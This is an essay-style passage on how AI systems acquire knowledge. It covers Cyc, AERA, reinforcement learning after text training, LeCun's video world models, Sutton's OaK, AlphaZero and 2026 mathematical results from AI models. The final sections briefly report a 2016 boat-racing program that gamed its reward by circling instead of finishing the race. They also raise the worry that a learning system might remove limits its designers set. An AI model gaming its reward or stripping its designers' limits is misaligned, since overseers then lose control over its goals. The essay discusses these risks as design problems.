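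Language models may make such systems easier to fill. In *LLMs as Knowledge Workers*, Nirenburg, McShane and colleagues (2026) have a language model propose new entries, which a program checks against a hand-designed scheme of concepts. But the entries come from a system that learned them, so success would not count against the practical claim. Cyc is strong evidence for that claim, although one project can't rule out a better way to write knowledge by hand.

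### Growing from a small seed

Thórisson and Kremelberg argued that understanding requires knowledge that the learner has tested for itself. Thórisson has helped to build a system, AERA, on that principle. Its programmers write only a *seed*: some goals, a few commands and a little starting knowledge. AERA is meant to do the rest itself.

AERA stores what it learns as many small models, each of which links one pattern to another. *The Construction of Reality in an AI* (2023) explains that AERA can run a model in either direction. For example, in one model, a hand at position 4 that moves by 6 ends up at position 10. Running the model forwards predicts where the hand will be, and running it backwards from the goal of having the hand at 10 gives the command "move by 6". AERA keeps adding models and discounts those that perform badly.

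In *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement*, Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues (2013) tested AERA on interviews. Two of its developers sat at a table with coloured cubes and spheres, and one gave the other instructions such as "take a blue cube" and "put it there", pointing to a place. AERA's seed contained four commands (move the hand, grab, release and point), models of what the commands do, and the kinds of input to expect, such as colour and speech. After watching for about two and a half minutes, AERA could take either role without a mistake. It had learned that "there" goes with pointing, and that it could get an object moved by asking the other person to do it.

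The second experiment used a vocabulary of 100 words, and the interviewer asked about recycling bottles, cans and newspapers. The researchers supplied no grammar. AERA watched for about 20 hours and then, according to Nivel and colleagues, made no mistakes in word order, timing, gestures or answers.

AERA learned impressively from very little data, but it mostly learned how to conduct an interview. A system could correctly answer, without understanding why, that recycling a can costs 5% as much as making a new one. The speakers were AERA's own developers, and the speech recogniser could output only the 100 permitted words. OpenAERA's *Welcome to AERA* describes the system as still under development, and the project's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that many engineering problems are only partly solved.

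AERA's seed includes predefined rules about what grabbing does, which AERA can check whenever it grabs something. Thórisson and Kremelberg held that predefined rules cannot be grounded, but Thórisson's own system suggests that a programmer's rule can be. The seed also limits what the system can learn. In *Seed-Programmed Autonomous General Learning*, Thórisson (2020) requires that the seed refer to things the system can observe from "birth", and that anything new share at least one feature with what the system already knows.

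### Human text, then reinforcement

Developers of large language models write almost no facts into them by hand. Instead, they train the models on human text, and the reinforcement learning that follows depends on that text more than one might expect.

Suppose a model makes four attempts at a mathematical problem, and a checking program gives the one correct answer a score of 1 and the others 0. A common method subtracts the average score, 0.25, from each, which leaves the correct attempt with 0.75 and the others with −0.25. Training then makes the steps in the correct attempt more probable and the steps in the others less probable. But if all four attempts fail, each score equals the average, and the model learns nothing. A network with random weights would almost never write a correct solution, so training would have almost nothing to reinforce. Learning from human text first enables the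 model to succeed sometimes. People therefore supply examples and a way of scoring answers, whereas Lenat's staff had to supply the knowledge itself.

### Learning a world model from video

Yann LeCun, who designed the convolutional network in the late 1980s, thinks text is the wrong place to start. He argues that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the largest chatbot learns from all the text online. Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reports that LeCun left Meta after twelve years and raised about a billion dollars for AMI, a company that builds world models.

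In earlier talks LeCun put numbers on this. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry around two million bytes per second, so the child has received

16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes,

which is about as much as the text that trains a large language model. The comparison is weaker than it sounds. Most frames of a video nearly repeat the one before, while a sentence such as "cups break when they fall" condenses many hours of watching. LeCun replies that repetition is useful, because it lets a learner discover what goes with what. But people blind from birth receive none of those bytes and still understand the physical world very well, so the amount of visual data can't be what matters most.

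Ordinary video prediction networks predict every pixel, so when a video shows a tree in the wind, they waste computation on leaf movements that nobody could predict. LeCun's networks instead turn each part of a video into a list of numbers, and predict the list for a hidden part from the list for a visible part. These lists can leave out the leaf movements. But a network that turned everything into zeros would predict perfectly without learning anything, so the designers have to add something to prevent this.

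The best-known result is Meta's V-JEPA 2, from 2025. Its developers trained it on more than a million hours of internet video, then on less than 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm, so that it could predict the effects of the arm's movements. A person gives the system a picture of the desired result. The system compares many possible movements, picks those whose predicted outcome is closest to the picture, carries out the first one and plans again. In laboratories that were not in its training data, it succeeded in 65% to 80% of attempts to pick up and place objects, depending on the object. This suggests that recorded experience can prepare a system for action, though a four-year-old can do far more than move a cup across a table.

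### Learning from one's own actions, without end

Silver and Sutton want agents whose experience comes from their own actions and continues for years. In "Welcome to the Era of Experience", they propose that rewards come from the agent's environment rather than from people's opinions of its plans. If you asked such an agent to improve your fitness, its reward might depend on your resting heart rate and how well you sleep.

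Sutton's own design, which he presented in 2025, is called OaK, for "options and knowledge". A household robot built this way would repeat five steps:

1. It forms a feature, such as "the cup is in my hand".
2. It sets itself the task of making the feature true.
3. It learns a way of acting that does this, which Sutton calls an option.
4. It learns to predict what happens when it uses the option.
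5. It plans with these predictions, so it can think about carrying the cup to the sink without planning every movement of its fingers.

The new plans and predictions then suggest further features. No programmer tells the robot about cups.

OaK needs networks that can learn indefinitely, but ordinary networks lose old knowledge and gradually lose the ability to learn. Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues showed the second problem in 2024 by training a network to tell apart one pair of image categories after another. Its accuracy fell from 89% on an early pair to 77% on the 2,000th. The researchers could largely prevent the decline by continually resetting a few of the least useful units to random values.

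Some robots have learned quickly from their own actions. In 2022 Philipp Wu and colleagues put a four-legged robot on its back, and without any training in simulation it learned to roll over, stand up and walk in an hour. When they started pushing it, it learned within ten minutes to withstand the pushes or get back up. But the robot learned one skill from one reward, and nobody has yet shown that an agent of this kind can build up broad knowledge over years.

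Sutton hopes to change that. In July 2026, after calling current methods "weak and inefficient", he founded a company, Oak Lab. Its goal is an agent that learns in real time on about 20 watts, roughly what a human brain uses (Constantin, 2026, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*). Sutton is also involved in a "robot kindergarten" in Beijing. He told the Chinese news outlet Yicai that ordinary robots break if they experiment for long, so the project is developing robots that can survive months of trial and error (金, 2026, *重磅｜对话强化学习之父萨顿*).

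| Design | Initial state | Source of experience | What corrects errors | What stays fixed after release | Results by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten knowledge (Cyc) | Everything: rules, facts and reasoners | None of its own | Staff, helped by software that flags contradictions | Everything, until staff change it | Commercial uses, but no sign of general intelligence |
| Seed (AERA) | Goals, commands and a few models | Watching people, then acting | Failed predictions | Its basic motivations | Faultless interviews with 100 words |
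| Text, then reinforcement | Architecture, learning rule and a way of scoring answers | Human text, then the model's own attempts | Prediction errors, human judges and checking programs | Usually the weights | Open-ended conversation, software and proofs of famous conjectures |
| World model from video | Architecture and prediction task | Recorded video and some robot recordings | Differences between predictions and what follows | Usually the weights | Simple handling of objects in new places |
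| Continual agent (OaK) | Reward and learning algorithms | The agent's own actions | Rewards and failed predictions | Reward and learning algorithms | Single skills, such as walking |

### The Bitter Lesson, and what AlphaZero began with

In his short 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", Sutton explained why he expects designs like Cyc to lose. He looked back over seventy years of AI research, including work on chess, Go, speech and vision. Researchers kept building their own knowledge of the subject into their systems, which helped for a while and satisfied them personally. Then computers became faster, and general methods that could use the extra computation overtook those systems. He named two such methods, search and learning.

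The essay covers search as well as learning. One of its main examples is Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997 by examining about 200 million positions a second. It judged those positions by thousands of features that its makers had largely designed by hand. So the essay's historical examples support using computation over handwritten expertise, but they don't all support learning.

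Gary Marcus, the cognitive scientist who later wrote with Lenat about Cyc, had already argued in "Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence" (2018) that the most successful learners had a great deal built in. AlphaZero, which Google's DeepMind introduced in 2017, is the obvious case, because it learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi without any human games. It worked like this:

1. A network looks at the position, gives each legal move a probability and estimates who will win.
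2. A search program uses the rules of the game to try out promising moves and the replies to them, and asks the network about the positions that result.
3. AlphaZero plays a move that the search favours.
4. After the game, training adjusts the network so that its probabilities come closer to the search's choices and its estimates closer to the actual result.

The network's knowledge of strategy came entirely from playing against itself. But DeepMind's programmers supplied the rules and wrote the search, and AlphaZero learned neither. The search was no minor aid. DeepMind measured its effect in AlphaGo Zero, an earlier version for Go alone, which had a rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it. On the usual rating formula, the network alone could expect to win

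1 / (1 + 10^((5,185 − 3,055)/400)) ≈ 1 game in 200,000

against the same network with search.

Later work answers half of Marcus's point. In 2019 DeepMind introduced MuZero, which learned a model of how a game unfolds and used it to search for moves. It matched AlphaZero at all three games, though it was still given the legal moves in the current position. Most of the built-in rules were therefore unnecessary, but the search method was still designed by hand rather than learned from data.

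Sutton can accept this, since search is on his list. He objects to building in knowledge of a particular subject, and most of what Marcus points to is general machinery, so they disagree less than the titles of their essays suggest. The rules of chess are the exception, because they are knowledge of one subject. But unlike a description of a kitchen's contents, they are short, exact and certain, so it makes sense to type them in.

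Language models are a harder case for Sutton because they use enormous amounts of computation, as his essay recommends, but get their knowledge from people, which it warns against. He told Patel that he expects systems that learn from experience to eventually overtake language models.

### Do current models only pass on what people know?

Sutton made a stronger claim at a conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. As 金 (2026) reported in *强化学习之父：静态数据模式已达天花板，下一代AI路线靠经验*, he argued that today's models mainly pass on human knowledge and cannot discover knowledge for themselves. He blamed this on their lack of goals and rewards.

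One counterexample had appeared two months earlier, in May 2026, when an OpenAI model disproved a 1946 conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Erdős had proposed a limit on how fast the maximum number of pairs exactly one unit apart, among n points in a plane, grows with n. The model found arrangements that break this limit, using ideas from a distant branch of mathematics. People improved on the result substantially within weeks, according to Quanta Magazine. Slashdot's *OpenAI Claims It Solved an 80-Year-Old Math Problem* (2026) describes the model as a general-purpose one, not a special system for mathematics.

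On 6 October OpenAI released 372 results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture concerns problems such as dividing the members of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. A fast method from the 1990s always achieves at least 87.8% of the maximum number of such links. The conjecture implies that guaranteeing anything better is as hard as a huge family of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

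In *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson quotes his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, on her first impressions of a proof written by a model. She had spent years working towards a proof herself. She found the paper horribly written and full of irrelevant citations, but wrote that it "invents a completely new bizarre code", unlike those that researchers in the field had been using. A computer checked the proof in Lean, a language for formal proofs, before any person understood it, so it is hard to see how the model could have been passing on an argument that someone already had.

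In some cases the models contradicted what experts believed. Multiplying two n × n tables of numbers by the school method takes about n³ multiplications, and since the 1960s mathematicians had tried to find the lowest possible exponent. Many were confident that it was 2. In November OpenAI proved that it is exactly 9/4 (Aaronson, *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, 2026). For n = 1,000, ignoring constant factors, this reduces a billion multiplications to about 5.6 million. The same month, Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis in 17.4 million lines of Lean (Aaronson, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

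Sutton's claim is false as a claim about all current models. The models did learn their methods from human papers, as a defender of Sutton could point out, but so do mathematicians, and nobody concludes that mathematicians only pass on what their teachers knew. A defender could also say that we hear mostly about the successes. In August the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown admitted, in a comment that thezvi quotes in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, that the company had tried other major problems and failed. Those failures matter for judging how reliable the models are, but they don't make the discoveries any less new.

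Sutton's underlying view may still be right if the discoveries came from reinforcement learning, since trying a proof and finding out whether it works is a kind of first-hand experience. He cites AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that learned to prove theorems this way. According to his paper with Silver, it began with about 100,000 proofs by people and then produced 100 million of its own.

An experiment by the Chinese company DeepSeek gives some idea of how much reinforcement contributes. In January 2025 the company took a model that had learned from text and trained it further by reinforcement alone, rewarding correct final answers and a tidy format but providing no worked solutions. The model's accuracy on a competition for strong American school students rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

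Yang Yue and colleagues questioned what such gains mean later that year. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each try, its chance of solving it at least once in k tries is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each try has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 independent tries. Yue and colleagues found that, given enough tries, text-trained models could solve at least as many problems as the same models after reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning seemed to make good answers more frequent without adding new ones. Other researchers found that longer reinforcement learning did extend what a model could solve, so the question isn't settled.

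Even if reinforcement only makes good steps more frequent, it can let a model find a long proof that it would otherwise never find. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete a hundred steps without error about once in 38,000 attempts. At 99.9% per step, it will succeed about nine times out of ten. The 2026 results therefore probably required both human text, which supplied the concepts and methods, and experience with checked attempts, which supplied the ability to complete a long argument.

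They also needed a handwritten program to check Lean proofs, which applies explicit logical rules much as Cyc's reasoners do. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), the logician Jeremy Avigad speaks of combining the insights of machine learning with the precision of mathematics. Lenat and Marcus had proposed a similar partnership in 2023, in which language models and logical reasoning would check each other.

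Sutton's case is stronger outside mathematics. A computer can check a proof in Lean any number of times, but testing whether a drug works requires patients and takes months. A model's success with proofs also does not show that it could learn to run a kitchen. The models that worked out the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 discovered rules by acting, but only in a small artificial world that responds immediately.

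### What learning costs the builder

Turing saw that learning machines have a drawback. The teacher, he wrote, will often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", although still able to predict the machine's behaviour to some extent. He contrasted this with ordinary programming, where the programmer aims to have a clear picture of the machine's state at every moment.

Cyc can list each step behind an answer, with the source of each fact, so someone who finds a mistake can correct the rule responsible. Nobody can do that with a language model, and Nanda and colleagues had to work hard to decipher even a network that only did clock arithmetic. AERA might avoid this problem, because it learns its models but stores them as explicit patterns that a person can read. It is unclear whether anyone could still follow millions of such patterns.

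How much this ignorance matters depends on whether someone can check the results. People can rely on the Unique Games proof, although nobody fully understands the model that produced it, because Lean has checked each step. No comparable tool exists for checking medical advice or a robot that looks after a child, so the builder has to rely more on knowing how the system reaches its decisions, or on extensive testing.

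Goals are a further difficulty, because a system can't learn from success and failure until something counts as success. Nivel and colleagues bar AERA from rewriting its own motivations, since it might otherwise remove the limits its designers set. LeCun's 2022 proposal likewise gives agents basic drives that learning cannot alter. Fixed goals make it more important to get them right at the start, which is difficult even in a game. In 2016 OpenAI trained a program to race a boat, with points for hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and drove the boat in circles there, crashing and catching fire. It scored about 20% more than human players without finishing the race.

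Silver and Sutton would let people's feedback adjust the reward over time, so that a badly chosen one need not be permanent. Sutton also suggests rewarding an agent for learning itself. A baby, he told 金, plays with a toy until it stops learning anything from it, then turns to something else. One could measure progress as

reward = prediction error before − prediction error after.

If playing with a new toy cuts the error from 0.5 to 0.3, the reward is 0.2. A familiar toy gives no reward because the error is already close to zero. Static on an untuned television gives none either, because the error stays high however long the agent watches. This is a good way to keep an agent exploring, but the agent can make as much progress at picking its owner's locks as at washing dishes, so it still needs some other goal to determine which to learn.

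Testing is harder too if the system keeps changing. Suppose a company tests a household robot 3,000 times and sees no dangerous mistake. If the true rate were one in 1,000, the chance of such a clean record would be

0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 5%,

so the company can be fairly confident that the rate is lower, at least in conditions like those of the test. If the weights stay fixed, that result still applies a year later and to every copy. If each robot learns from its own household, the company has tested none of the robots that its customers own a month later. Microsoft had a taste of this in 2016 with Tay, a chatbot meant to learn from its conversations on Twitter. Users taught it to post racist messages, and the company took it offline within a day.

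Turing thought some of this was unavoidable. He wrote that learned processes do not produce completely certain results, because "if they did they could not be unlearnt". A developer can limit the risk by collecting experience from many robots, training a new version on it, and testing that version before releasing it. Companies already update language models in much the same way. But this gives up part of what Sutton wants, because a robot that scalds someone with a kettle could not learn from it until the next release.
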